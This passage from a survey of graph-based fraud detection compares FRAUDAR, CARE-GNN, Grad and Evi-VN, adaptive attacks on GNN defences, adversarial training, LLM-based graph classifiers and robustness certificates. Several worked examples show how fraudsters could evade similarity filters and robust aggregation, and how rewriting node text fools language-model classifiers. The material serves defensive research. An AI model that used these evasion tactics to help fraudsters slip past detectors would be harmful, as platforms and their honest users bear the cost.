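The algorithm returns the three fakes and their two customers, with a score of 0.58, the same as if F1 had not followed P. If all three fakes followed P, the best set would include P and score 0.68. The camouflage would then have made the fraud more visible, but the algorithm would also have flagged P, an innocent celebrity. In experiments by Hooi and colleagues, camouflage aimed at the most popular products similarly made sparse fraud groups easier to catch.

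### What FRAUDAR guarantees

The returned set always has at least half the highest possible score. Let S\* be the best set and g\* its score. Every node in S\* must have links within S\* that weigh at least g\* in total, because removing a node with less would raise the average. Just before the algorithm removes the first member of S\*, all of S\* is still there, so that member's links still weigh at least g\*. The algorithm removes the node whose links weigh the least, so every other remaining node's links weigh at least as much. Adding up these weights over all the remaining nodes counts each link twice, so the score at that moment is at least g\*/2.

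This guarantee applies to the score, not to the share of fraudsters caught. Hooi and colleagues also prove that the returned set contains at least one fraudulent node if the densest fraudulent group has more than twice the score of the densest honest group. Catching every fraudster and nobody else requires stronger conditions.

The guarantee also limits how many links a fraud group can have without being detected. With m fakes and n customers, the limit is

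2(m + n) · g · log(m/λ + 5)

where g is the score of the returned set and λ is the smallest share of any customer's links that come from fakes. On TripAdvisor, with 50 fakes, between 100 and 1,000 customers and λ = 0.5, the group must contain less than 2% of its possible links. That is fewer than one fake review per customer on average. Lowering λ to 0.04 would raise the limit by only about half. However, the limit is higher in graphs with dense honest groups, and a fraudster can stay below it by spreading the work over more accounts.

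### Tests on Amazon and Twitter

Hooi and colleagues added groups of 200 fake users and 200 customers to a sample of Amazon reviews. They tested four kinds of fakes: those with no camouflage, those with random camouflage, those with links to popular products, and hijacked accounts with a real history. The F-measure, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged users who are fake, was above 0.95 in all four cases once each fake reviewed at least eight customers. These fakes were very active, since a typical user in the sample had written about one review.

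The largest test used a Twitter graph from July 2009, with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion links. The algorithm found a group of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of the possible links between them present. Hooi and colleagues then sampled 125 accounts from each side and mixed them with two control groups so that the labellers didn't know which were which. The labels were based on profiles and tweets rather than links, so they were a fair check on the algorithm.

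| Accounts | Fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
|---|---|
| Followers in the group | 57% |
| Accounts they followed | 40% |
| Controls with similar numbers of followers | 25% |
| Random controls | 12% |

Among accounts whose profiles were still available, 62% of the followers and 42% of the accounts they followed had advertised one of two follower-buying services. The claim that a majority used such services therefore holds only for the followers. The test found fraud but didn't confirm that every account in the group was fraudulent.

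The test also doesn't show how much fraud the algorithm missed. FRAUDAR returns a dense group instead of labeling every node, so it would miss a lone scammer or a small ring. It is useful alongside a collective classifier but can't replace one.

The theorem on camouflage holds even if a fraudster knows the algorithm and adds any links they like to honest objects. The Twitter test doesn't show how fraudsters would react to the algorithm, because the data date from seven years before it.

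### CARE-GNN: choosing which neighbours to trust

CARE-GNN, a detector Dou and colleagues designed to counter camouflage, labels individual nodes. For each node, it drops the neighbours that seem least similar and averages over the rest.

To compare two nodes, a small neural network gives each a fraud score between −1 and 1 based on its own attributes. Their similarity is 1 minus the difference between these scores. The network learns from labelled examples, so it can give more weight to the attributes that matter for fraud, which a general measure of similarity can't do.

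Suppose a fraudulent review scores 0.8 and its four neighbours score 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2. Its similarities to them are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0. If CARE-GNN keeps half the neighbours, it keeps the first two, whose average score is 0.65. Averaging all four would give only 0.3.

CARE-GNN sets the share of neighbours to keep separately for each kind of link, starting at 50% and adjusting it during training. After each pass through the training data, it measures the average distance between known fraudsters and their kept neighbours. If that distance has not grown, the share rises by 2 percentage points; otherwise it falls by 2. The adjustment stops once rises and falls roughly balance over ten passes. CARE-GNN then averages the kept neighbours for each kind of link and gives more weight to the kinds with a higher share.

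Trained on 40% of the data, CARE-GNN had an AUC of 76% on Yelp and 90% on Amazon, compared with 52% and 74% for a GCN. The best earlier fraud detector, which also filtered neighbours, reached 62% and 86%. Filtering clearly helped, but on Amazon the small network that scores nodes by their attributes did about as well on its own as the full system, so the links added little there.

The filter can fail when fraudsters also disguise their attributes. Suppose the fraudster rewords the fraudulent review in the example and its score falls from 0.8 to 0. Its most similar neighbours are now those with scores of 0.1 and −0.2. CARE-GNN keeps these two and discards the fraudulent neighbours that could have revealed the fraud.

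Dou and colleagues tested CARE-GNN only on recorded data with imperfect labels. The Yelp labels came from the site's own filter, so fake reviews that the filter missed count as honest. On Amazon, users counted as fraudulent if fewer than 20% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful", which may reflect the quality of their reviews more than their honesty.

### Grad: generating new links

If fraudsters look like benign users and interact with them, their attributes and recorded neighbours provide little information for a filter to use. Grad instead generates additional links between users who seem to belong to the same class.

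One detector first shuffles all users and divides them into groups of 32, which breaks up the neighbourhoods that fraudsters have built around themselves. A neural network then learns from labelled users to give members of the same class similar representations. The network subtracts the neighbours' average from each user's own value, which preserves a mismatch that averaging the two would blur. If a fraudster has a score of −1 and its neighbours average 2, the result is −3, while an honest user with a score of −1 whose neighbours also average −1 gets 0.

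The new links come from a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. In training, the model learns to remove random noise added to the table of links in each group. It then starts from noise and produces a new table in 100 steps. At each step, Grad steers it towards links between users with similar representations and away from giving anyone too many links. The final detector combines the new links with the recorded ones and learns how much weight to give each set.

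The table shows the AUC in percent. The small WeChat Pay test used 4,371 labelled users for both training and testing. The large test used those users for training and all the others for testing. BWGNN is an earlier GNN designed to detect sharp differences between neighbours.

| Detector | Amazon | Yelp | WeChat Pay, small | WeChat Pay, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, attributes only | 94 | 81 | 90 | 87 |
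| GCN | 85 | 60 | 85 | 76 |
| CARE-GNN | 88 | 78 | 82 | out of memory |
| BWGNN | 97 | 90 | 91 | 87 |
| Grad without new links | 98 | 85 | 91 | 77 |
| Grad | 98 | 99 | 92 | 94 |

The SVM, which ignores links, beat CARE-GNN in all three tests that CARE-GNN could run, so choosing neighbours carefully was not enough to make links worthwhile. On WeChat Pay, even BWGNN barely beat the SVM. Grad did much better in the large test, and its drop to 77% without the new links suggests that those links made the difference. Its 99% on Yelp mainly means that it can reproduce the decisions of Yelp's filter, so the score is less impressive than it looks.

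Grad is the only one of these methods tested on a live platform. On WeChat Pay, its AUC was 93%, compared with 78% and 80% for two models already in use. The fraudsters there were real and free to adapt, but *Grad* gives a single result, so it doesn't show whether performance fell over time. A fraudster who knew about Grad would probably gain more from imitating honest users more closely than from dealing with them, since the new links depend on how similar users seem.

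### Evi-VN: bringing in outside evidence

Another response is to look for evidence that the graph doesn't contain. Tao, Wu and Jiang (2026), in *Evi-VN*, trained 13 models, 12 of them GNNs, and found that the models tended to fail on the same nodes. They call a node hard if at least half the models misclassify it or classify it with low confidence. In their main dataset, MGTAB, which contains 10,199 labelled Twitter accounts, 18% of accounts were hard. When they tested each model, they used only the other 12 to choose the hard nodes, so that its own mistakes didn't affect the choice. Accuracy was still 42 percentage points lower on hard nodes than on the rest.

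Evi-VN extends an existing detector. One classifier uses outside evidence, such as text, images or account statistics, to predict which nodes are hard. A second uses the same evidence to estimate the probability q that a hard node is fraudulent. Evi-VN then adds two artificial nodes to the graph, one for fraud and one for honest behaviour, and links each hard node to the one the evidence favours. The link's strength is proportional to 2|q − 0.5|, which is 0.8 when q is 0.9 but only 0.2 when q is 0.6. Information flows only from the artificial node to the real one. A final classifier combines the scores from all the parts.

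Average accuracy on MGTAB rose from 86.1% to 92.8% overall and from 53% to 67% on hard nodes. CARE-GNN improved from 90.6% to 92.6%. Most of the average gain came from the added evidence rather than the artificial nodes, since simply combining the original detector's score with the evidence score gave 91.7%. The evidence was less external than the name suggests, because on MGTAB it came from the same released account data as the GNNs' attributes.

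The results on 608,458 Yelp reviews raise more doubt about what the evidence contributes. A large language model read each hard review with some context and estimated the probability of fraud. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as that model, the average AUC rose from 86.9% to 93.5%. When Tao and colleagues shuffled the model's scores among the hard reviews, the AUC fell by only 1.35 points. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore didn't depend on which review got which score, and must have come from other parts of the system.

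Evi-VN also raised accuracy by 15 points on fraudulent refund claims and 35 points on scam phone calls. But the calls were synthetic, and AI-generated reviews in the refund data were easy to tell from real ones. None of the six datasets contains fraudsters reacting to Evi-VN. Fraudsters also control much of the evidence it uses, since they write the reviews and supply the photographs. If a platform started using such evidence, they would have a reason to disguise it too.

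### When fraudsters react

A detector can do well on recorded data and much worse after its launch because spammers switch to existing methods that it catches less often. Suppose 100 spammers use three methods, which earn 10, 8 and 5 if nobody catches them. Eighty use the first method and ten use each of the others. A new detector catches 90% of the first kind of spam, 20% of the second and 10% of the third, so on recorded data it catches 72 + 2 + 1 = 75 of the 100 spammers. After its launch, the average earnings fall to 1, 6.4 and 4.5, so the other spammers have a reason to switch to the second method. If they all do, the detector catches only 20% of spammers, compared with 75% on recorded data. It is still useful, because the most a spammer can expect to earn has fallen from 10 to 6.4.

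Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, simulated this kind of choice. Their spammer had five strategies for posting fake reviews and picked whichever did the most damage against the detector in use. They tested it against several detectors, including FRAUDAR, and found that any single fixed detector missed some of the spam. This is consistent with the camouflage theorem, which covers extra links to honest objects but not changes to the fraudulent links themselves.

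They also measured damage by the effect on a business's estimated revenue instead of the number of missed reviews, and the two measures could differ widely. Suppose moderators can check 100 reviews, and a spammer posts 100 crude fakes from new accounts and five careful ones from high-reputation accounts. If the detector ranks the crude fakes first, the moderators catch 95% of the fakes but miss the five that readers trust most.

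Their own system, Nash-Detect, combines several detectors and trains in a repeated game against a simulated spammer. The spammer shifts towards strategies that worked, and the system reweights the detectors to reduce the damage. In simulations on three review datasets, the trained system limited the damage from any mixture of the five spamming strategies. This is better evidence of robustness than a high score on old data, although a real spammer could use a strategy that wasn't tested.

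Real platforms could measure directly how fraudsters adapt to detectors, but published evidence is rare. Facebook had no reports of adaptation after launching Deep Entity Classification, although its reviewers could have missed convincing fakes. WeChat Pay could also miss successful disguises, because its experts check the users that the model flags and their decisions help update it, so they never see a fraudster whose new disguise works. To detect such disguises, a platform would also need experts to check a random sample of the users that the model passes.

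## Which defences for graph neural networks survive an attacker who knows them?

Most defences for graph neural networks lose much of their advantage once the adversary adapts the attack to them. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) designed a separate attack for each of seven popular defences. Under these attacks, almost half did worse than an undefended graph convolutional network. Adversarial training has since given better results, but only against changed links. As of late 2026, no published test appears to show a defence withstanding an informed adversary who changes both attributes and links.

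An attack is adaptive if its designer knows the defence and takes it into account. Most defences clean the graph before classifying it, limit the influence of unusual neighbours, or train the network on attacked graphs. Each approach has different weaknesses that an adaptive attack can exploit.

### Cleaning the graph

The best-known cleaning method comes from *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019), which examined the links around a node after an attack. Every original neighbour shared at least one attribute with the node, so the links to nodes with no shared attributes all came from the attack. The defence therefore removes links between dissimilar nodes, in a single pass over the links, before the GNN processes the graph.

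The method measures similarity with the Jaccard index, which *Are All Edges Necessary?* (2022) writes as

similarity(u, v) = M₁₁ / (M₀₁ + M₁₀ + M₁₁)

M₁₁ is the number of attributes that both nodes have, and M₀₁ and M₁₀ count those that only one of them has. The method is based on the observation that attacks of the time added links more often than they removed them and tended to connect dissimilar nodes.

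Suppose A3 is linked to its accomplice A1 and has just gained a link to an honest account, H1. A1's profile contains the words "cheap", "loan", "cash" and "win", and H1's contains "garden", "school", "choir" and "village". The filter removes links with a similarity of 0.1 or less.

| Words in A3's profile | Similarity to A1 | Similarity to H1 | Link removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap, loan, cash, call | 3/5 = 0.6 | 0/8 = 0 | A3 to H1 |
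| cheap, loan, cash, call, garden | 3/6 = 0.5 | 1/8 = 0.125 | none |
| garden, school, choir, call | 0/8 = 0 | 3/5 = 0.6 | A3 to A1 |

With the original profile, the filter removes the camouflage, as intended. One extra word is enough to keep the link to H1. If A3 copies three of H1's words and drops three of its own, the filter removes the link to the accomplice and keeps the link to the honest account, which helps the adversary. CARE-GNN's learned filter can fail in the same way.

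An adversary who can change only links can also evade the filter. Among thousands of honest accounts, some will already share a few words with A3, and the adversary can link A3 to those. The adversary can also cut A3's links to its accomplices, which the filter cannot restore because it only removes links. Cleaning by similarity therefore protects against little more than new links added without regard to similarity.

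Node injection can also get past the filter. On Cora, the attack in *GANI* (2022) lowered the accuracy of a GCN with Jaccard cleaning from 83.6% to 78.4%, while five earlier attacks left it at 81.5% or higher. This loss is modest, so the filter still offered some protection against an adversary who couldn't edit existing profiles.

### Limiting the influence of outlying neighbours

A GCN averages over a node's neighbours, and a single extreme neighbour can distort that average without limit. Robust aggregation replaces the average with something closer to a median. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) started from the medoid, the member of a group with the smallest total distance to the others. Choosing a single member makes a network hard to train, so the method takes a weighted average that gives central members the most weight.

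A later version, Soft-Median-GDC, uses the distance cᵤ between each neighbour u and the median of the neighbourhood. Apart from a correction for the size of the representation, a neighbour's weight is proportional to

exp(−cᵤ / T)

where a smaller T gives outliers less weight. Before this step, the method also replaces the recorded links with weighted connections based on random walks, and keeps the 64 strongest for each node.

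In the three-account network, A3's neighbourhood, including A3 itself, has the scores 2, 2 and −1. If the adversary registers a new account with a score of −10 and links it to A3, the average falls from 1 to −1.75, and a detector that labels negative results "good" would label A3 "good". The median of the four scores is 0.5. The three original scores are each 1.5 away from it, and the new one is 10.5 away. With T = 1, the new account gets about 1/8,000 of the weight of each of the others, so the result stays very close to 1. Lowering the new account's score to −1,000 would make no difference.

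Ordinary neighbours are a greater problem. If A3 instead gains two honest friends with scores of −1, the neighbourhood is 2, 2, −1, −1 and −1. The plain average is 0.2, so an undefended detector still catches A3. The median is −1, which makes the two accomplices the outliers. The soft median is −0.9, so the defended detector misses A3. Plain averaging would have required four such friends to hide A3, so here the defence halves the number needed for relation camouflage.

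Robust aggregation protects against a few extreme neighbours, such as fake accounts with invented attributes. It doesn't stop an attacker from giving the target a majority of ordinary-looking neighbours, removing its links to accomplices, or editing the target's own profile.

*GNNGuard* (2020) presents a related defence that estimates each neighbour's importance and adjusts its influence. In the version that Mujkanovic and colleagues tested, each round compares the current representations of linked nodes, ignores neighbours whose cosine similarity is below 0.1 and reweights the rest. Because the defence compares representations instead of raw attributes, it can respond to what the network has learned. But it still relies on similarity as evidence that a neighbour is honest, and an adversary can imitate that similarity.

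### Attacks designed for the defence

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences, sorted them into categories and chose well-known examples before running any experiments. Earlier evaluations usually used attacks computed for an ordinary GCN. Such an attack may use much of its budget on links that the defence removes, which makes the defence look strong. The team used full knowledge of each defence and its parameters to design adaptive attacks, each meant to overcome whatever had made the earlier attacks ineffective.

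| Defence | How it works | How the adaptive attack dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Removes links between nodes with dissimilar attributes | Considered only links that the filter keeps |
| SVD-GCN | Keeps only the broad patterns in the adjacency matrix | Favoured links that survive this simplification |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaner graph and the classifier together | Planned against several trained copies of the model |
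| GRAND | Trains on many randomly altered copies of the data | Held the random choices fixed while planning poisoning |
| GNNGuard | Reduces the influence of dissimilar neighbours | Adjusted the filter so that it could assess every link |
| RGCN | Gives less weight to uncertain parts of a representation | Attacked the model directly |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Reduces the influence of outlying neighbours | Calculated distances to all nodes, including possible new neighbours |

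Mujkanovic and colleagues simplified a defence only while designing an attack on it. They then tested the attacked graph on the complete defence, so the simplifications could weaken an attack but not exaggerate its success.

SVD-GCN shows how misleading a non-adaptive test can be. Its designers had noticed that Nettack's changes mostly affected the fine detail of the adjacency matrix, so they discarded that detail. Mujkanovic and colleagues worked out which new links would survive this step, mainly those to well-connected nodes. On Cora-ML, changing 2% of the links, or about 100, cut accuracy to below 24%. The first working attack took three days to develop, compared with about half an hour for the one on Jaccard-GCN.

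Mujkanovic and colleagues compared defences across budgets by plotting accuracy against the number of changed links. For attacks on the whole test set, they measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a neural network that ignores links. A defender who expects accuracy to fall below that network's would do better to ignore the links too. An area of 0% means no advantage over that network, and 100% means perfect accuracy. For attacks on single nodes, they used the whole area under the curve.

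These scores were 40% lower on average under adaptive attacks than under attacks computed for a GCN. The 40% refers to the area, not to percentage points of accuracy. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage over the GCN in some settings, though a smaller one than their designers had reported. GRAND did well on CiteSeer but less well on Cora-ML. Most of the other defences made little difference or did harm.

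The comparison was generous to the defences because Mujkanovic and colleagues first adjusted the defences' settings to make them more robust against adaptive attacks. They did the same for the GCN. A better attack could still lower the scores, since withstanding one attack doesn't prove that a defence will withstand others.

Few real fraudsters know a detector's parameters, but to beat a similarity filter they only need to guess that it exists and find honest accounts that resemble their own. Mujkanovic and colleagues also found that attacks designed for one defence sometimes worked well on others, and they released their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A new defence that fails on these graphs isn't robust, but one that passes still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack designed for it, because even SVD-GCN would have partly passed without the graphs made specifically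 for it.

All these attacks changed only links. Six of the seven defences were not designed to resist changes to attributes. The exception, SVD-GCN, did little better than a GCN in preliminary tests, even against non-adaptive attribute changes. Mujkanovic and colleagues left attacks on both links and attributes to later work, partly because it is unclear how a budget should weigh a changed attribute against a changed link.

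### Training on attacked graphs

Adversarial training doesn't rely on a fixed idea of what a suspicious link looks like. *DeepRobust* (2020), which presents a software library of attacks and defences, describes it as two alternating steps. One finds changes to the graph that increase the network's errors, and the other adjusts the network's parameters to reduce them. In symbols, training looks for parameters θ that solve

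min over θ of max over G′ of Σ ℓ(f_θ(G′)ᵢ, yᵢ)

where G′ is any graph the adversary could produce within its budget, f_θ(G′)ᵢ is the prediction for node i, yᵢ is the true label and ℓ measures the error. The robust training of associative Markov networks has the same form, but there duality gives a convex problem. For a GNN, the two steps only approximate a solution.

Mujkanovic and colleagues left adversarial training out of their study, partly because its benefits were still in doubt. Much of that doubt came from the shared-graph problem that Gosch and colleagues identified, in which information about the test nodes leaks into training through predicted labels. An ordinary network trained on the clean graph predicted the labels of all unlabelled nodes, including the test nodes, and a second network then trained on those predictions while an adversary changed the links. The second network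 could learn each test node's predicted label from the node's attributes, without using the links.

In one test on Cora, this let a flexible network keep nearly constant accuracy under severe attacks because it had memorised the answers for the test nodes. For a GCN, adversarial training without the guessed labels sometimes reduced robustness.

Gosch and colleagues addressed the problem by using the inductive setting, where guessing labels for unlabelled training nodes provides no information about the test nodes. They also made one change to the network and one to the simulated adversary.

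The network was GPRGNN, which can learn how much to rely on each part of a node's surroundings. It computes

γ₀H + γ₁LH + γ₂L²H + … + γ₁₀L¹⁰H

H contains the scores that a small neural network computes for each node from that node's attributes alone. Multiplying by L mixes each node's scores with those of its neighbours, so L²H also includes scores from neighbours of neighbours. Training determines the weights γ₀ through γ₁₀, whereas a GCN's way of mixing is fixed.

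The simulated adversary had a limit on link changes across the whole graph, and at each node it could change at most half as many links as the node originally had. To show how this cap on each node affects training, suppose the network has only the first two weights, and gives ¼ to A3's own score of −1 and ¾ to the neighbourhood average of 1. A3's total is −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5, so the network labels it bad. A3 has two links, so the adversary can change only one. If it cuts a link, the average falls to 0.5 and the total to 0.125, which is still bad. With equal weights, the total would fall to −0.25 and the network would no longer label A3 bad. Training against one cut therefore tends to make the network rely more on A3's neighbours.

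Without the cap, the adversary can cut both links. The average is then A3's own score of −1, and A3 passes whatever the weights are. Using links no longer helps the model at nodes like A3, and ignoring them everywhere protects nodes with informative attributes. Gosch and colleagues saw this on a small social network, where training without the cap produced a GPRGNN that almost ignored the graph. Such a model withstands changed links only because it relies almost entirely on attributes.

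The table shows accuracy on CiteSeer, in percent. The attacks could change up to 25% of the links at the test nodes. Adversarial training used a budget of 20% and the per-node cap.

| Model | No attack | Attack with per-node cap | Attack without cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| GCN, adversarial training | 71.8 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 72.9 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
| GPRGNN | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
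| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |

Both the flexible network and the adversarial training improved robustness. Adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy under the capped attack by 19 points and the GCN's by 11. The trained GPRGNN lost less than four points to an attack that lowered the GCN's accuracy by almost 27, and training hardly changed GPRGNN's accuracy on the clean graph.

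Other graphs gave similar results. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia pages, the capped attack cut a GCN's accuracy from 74.6% to 35.4% and the trained GPRGNN's from 73.3% to 62.8%. On Squirrel, a network with heterophily, the trained GPRGNN was about four points less accurate than the GCN on the clean graph, but the attack cut its accuracy only from 37.8% to 33.8%, while the GCN's fell from 42.0% to 15.8%.

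These attacks used the trained model's own gradients, so they count as adaptive. The results also show that a network best resists the kind of attack it trained on, but a fraudster may not keep to the limits used in training. On CiteSeer, GPRGNN did slightly better against uncapped attacks when it had trained without the cap, and slightly better against capped attacks when it had trained with it.

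Some of the remaining accuracy may come from attributes rather than links. On arXiv, a citation network with about 170,000 papers, adversarial training doubled the number of link changes needed to push GPRGNN's accuracy below that of a network that ignored links. The links were therefore still useful under moderate attacks. Training on arXiv needed a modest amount of memory, less than 20 gigabytes, but payment graphs are far larger, with billions of nodes.

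The attributes stayed fixed throughout. If training makes a network rely more on a node's own attributes, an adversary who can change those attributes may fool it more easily. Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier works on adversarial training for GNNs, two of which covered changes to both attributes and links. All eight used the shared-graph setting, so their results don't show whether training against both kinds of change works on new nodes.

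### Language models as judges of links

Early cleaning methods compared lists of words. Language models can detect that two texts have similar meanings even if they share few words, so they should be better at identifying implausible links. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) tested this idea by using language models to turn each node's text into a vector and removing links between nodes whose vectors had a low cosine similarity.

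The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a GCN whose attributes came from TAPE, in which GPT-3.5 writes explanations of each text and a smaller language model converts the text and explanations into numbers. The attack, Metattack, changed 20% of the links in the training graph.

| Network | No attack | Attack | Attack, then cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.7 | 78.0 | 77.9 |
| PubMed | 93.1 | 84.9 | 94.2 |
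| Amazon products | 85.9 | 84.3 | 86.3 |
| arXiv papers from 2023 onwards | 74.5 | 71.3 | 74.9 |

On three of the four networks, the GCN performed better on the cleaned graph than on the original graph before the attack. The filter must therefore also have removed genuine links that misled the GCN. Removing them is useful, but it complicates the comparison because part of the gain is unrelated to the attack.

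On PubMed, changing the network worked about as well as cleaning the graph. GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own representation separate from its neighbours' average, reached 94.1% on the attacked graph with the same attributes and no cleaning. Both probably work by giving the text more influence relative to the damaged links. If so, neither would help much against an adversary who also controlled the text.

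The adversary in these tests didn't know about the filter. One who did could add only links between nodes with similar texts, just as the attack on Jaccard-GCN added only links between nodes that shared words. Ma and colleagues also found that the right threshold for the filter depended on the network's homophily. Their results show that language models improve an older defence against existing attacks, but not that the improvement would survive an attack designed for it.

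A more radical defence relies less on recorded links. *Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) describes RTA, a method that looks up relevant context for each node instead of depending on one neighbourhood. Under a link attack called SGA, RTA had the highest accuracy on all four networks tested, between 56.7% and 84.5%. MedianGCN, a robust-aggregation method, was more stable than ordinary GNNs but well behind RTA. SGA's changes are chosen using a simpler stand-in model, and the comparison omits accuracy on clean graphs, so it doesn't show how much of RTA's lead comes from robustness. An adversary who rewrites texts might also influence what RTA retrieves.

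### When the adversary can rewrite the text

*ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that classify the nodes of a new graph without any training on it. Some are GNNs that match nodes to descriptions of the classes. In others, a large language model classifies the nodes after receiving the graph as ordinary text or as specially encoded tokens. The attacks came after training. In the text attack, a language model replaced the text of 10%, 20% or 40% of the test nodes with fluent text of similar length. This is closer to what a capable fraudster would do than inserting hidden characters.

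The table shows the average loss as a percentage of each model's original accuracy.

| What makes the prediction | Links changed | Text rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GNN | 18 | 8 |
| Language model, graph given as text | 3 | 21 |
| Language model, graph given as tokens | 2 | 20 |

Replacing a GNN with a language model therefore protects against changed links but creates a larger weakness to changed text. *TrustGLM* (2025) likewise reported that models were more vulnerable to changes in whichever input they relied on more, text or links.

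More capable language models still had the weakness. Among those that received the graph as text, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and G1 lost almost no accuracy when links changed, while the older Vicuna lost 13%. When texts changed, the three newer models each lost more than 22% and Vicuna lost 16%. On WikiCS, rewriting 40% of the test pages cut Llama 3.1's accuracy from 73% to 42%. A model that understands text better can rely on it more, which an adversary who supplies the text can exploit.

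These numbers may overstate the damage. The attack required the new text to be fluent and about as long as the old one, but a rewritten article might be about a different subject, so the model's new answer could be reasonable. As with changed links, this objection is weaker in fraud detection, where the true label stays the same. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues planned their attacks on a stand-in GCN, so attacks designed for each model might do more damage.

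When tested on these models, existing graph defences did not consistently improve accuracy under attack, and some lowered it on clean graphs. A defence that helps a GNN trained on one graph may therefore be of little use to a general model applied to a new graph.

### Attacking links and text together

Ma and colleagues are among the few to have combined text and link attacks. They added text changes to Metattack's link changes and trained GCNs on the result. On PubMed, sentence-level rewriting lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 77.1% for a GCN using the language model E5-Large, and from 84.9% to 81.2% for one using TAPE. On Cora, the same rewriting made almost no difference to either model.

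These losses are much smaller than those Olatunji and colleagues found when they changed links and text after training. The main reason is probably that Ma and colleagues altered only the texts of the training nodes, which made up 10% of each graph. A fraudster who rewrites their own profile changes the text that the detector has to classify, so we can infer little about attribute camouflage from the small losses.

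Ma and colleagues also tested their cleaning method only against changed links. The combined attack on text and links would have been a more important test, because the method depends on the text being reliable. They suggest a stronger attack that would choose whichever change to text or links did the most damage at each step. Nettack already does this for words and links, but Ma and colleagues designed neither their attack nor their defence around the other.

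Olatunji and colleagues propose GALGUARD, which defends against changes to both text and links. A language model first corrects the altered text, and adapted GNN defences then deal with the links. Correcting text should work best against lookalike letters and hidden characters. A fluent profile written to resemble an honest user's has no such errors to correct. If the filter accepts that profile as genuine, the filter may keep its links to honest users and remove those to accomplices, as happened with A3.

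## What can be proved about a relational detector's robustness?

A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a detector's label for a node. The proof covers attacks within that budget that nobody has tried yet, whereas tests against known attacks can show that a defence fails but not that it will withstand new ones.

In the three-account network, the joint method labels A3 bad by a margin of one point. A single profile edit or link change can reduce that margin by at most one point, and ties count as bad, so A3's label is certified against any single change, but not against two.

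A certificate guarantees that a node's predicted label will stay the same under the stated kinds of change, up to the stated number, but not that the label is correct. If a fraudster is already classified as benign, the certificate may only guarantee that this won't change. Unless the method is exact, its failure to certify a node doesn't show whether an attack on that node exists. The bound for robust associative Markov networks is weaker than a certificate because it limits only the training loss.

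### Certificates for changed attributes

The first certificates for graph neural networks (GNNs) came from Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*. They cover a trained graph convolutional network (GCN) with yes-or-no attributes. For each target node, the method looks for the worst-case margin:

min over X′ of [score of the current label − score of another label]

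where X′ is any set of attributes the adversary could produce within its budget. If this minimum is positive for every other label, no permitted attack can change the prediction. In a two-layer GCN, only nodes within two steps of the target matter, which keeps the problem small.

The minimum is hard to compute because the GCN contains a non-linear function, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Zügner and Günnemann first work out the range over which an attack could move each input to this function. They then let a simulated adversary choose any output between the function's true value and the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of that range. For example, if an input can range from −1 to 2, the true output at 0 is 0, but the simulated adversary may choose anything up to 2/3.

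This turns the search into a linear program. The simulated adversary has more freedom than a real one, so if the margin stays positive against it, the margin against a real adversary must be positive too. Solving the dual program makes the computation faster, as in the training of robust Markov networks. Any feasible solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the margin, so the computer doesn't have to find the best one.

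The same calculation yields a candidate attack, which Zügner and Günnemann run on the real GCN. If the label changes, this proves the node is not robust. The two checks together left at most 30% of nodes undecided at any budget.

The table shows the percentage of nodes certified against 12 attribute changes, along with accuracy on nodes whose labels the GCN had not seen. The adversary could spread the changes over the target's neighbourhood but alter at most 1% of the attributes at any one node, which is 28 words on Cora-ML and 5 on PubMed. Robust training penalised the GCN whenever a node's worst-case margin fell below a set value.

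| Network | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, robust training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 17 | 76 | 67 | 68 |
| Cora-ML | 54 | 91 | 83 | 83 |
| PubMed | 15 | 63 | 86 | 86 |

Robust training greatly increased the share of certified nodes with almost no loss of accuracy. However, it also enforced a margin on the unlabelled nodes, which make up 90% of the nodes that the method then certified. The proofs are valid for those nodes, but the certified share might be lower among accounts that join after training.

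Nodes surrounded by others with the same predicted label were the most robust. On Cora-ML, almost every node certified against 50 or more changes had at least 80% of its two-step neighbourhood in its own class. Fake accounts like those on Renren would probably be hard to certify as malicious, because most of their friends are honest.

A later method, in *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024), gives tighter bounds for attribute changes and computes them faster.

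### Certificates for changed links

Changed links are harder to handle because they alter how the network combines its nodes. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, avoid part of the difficulty by choosing a simpler kind of GNN. It first scores each node from that node's own attributes, then averages the scores, weighting each one by how often a random walk from the target visits the node. At each step, the walk follows a random link with probability α and otherwise jumps back to the target.

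With α = 0.85, a walk from A3 spends about 40% of its time at A3, which scores −1, and 60% at A1 and A2, which each score 2. A3's average score is about 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, so the network labels it bad.

An adversary who changes links tries to steer the walk towards nodes with favourable scores. Bojchevski and Günnemann's method finds the best attack exactly if the only limit is on the number of changes at each node. The best changes at each node don't depend on where the walk began, so an algorithm can keep improving them until no further change helps. One run for each pair of labels covers every node in the graph. Apart from exact ties, any node without a certificate can be attacked successfully.

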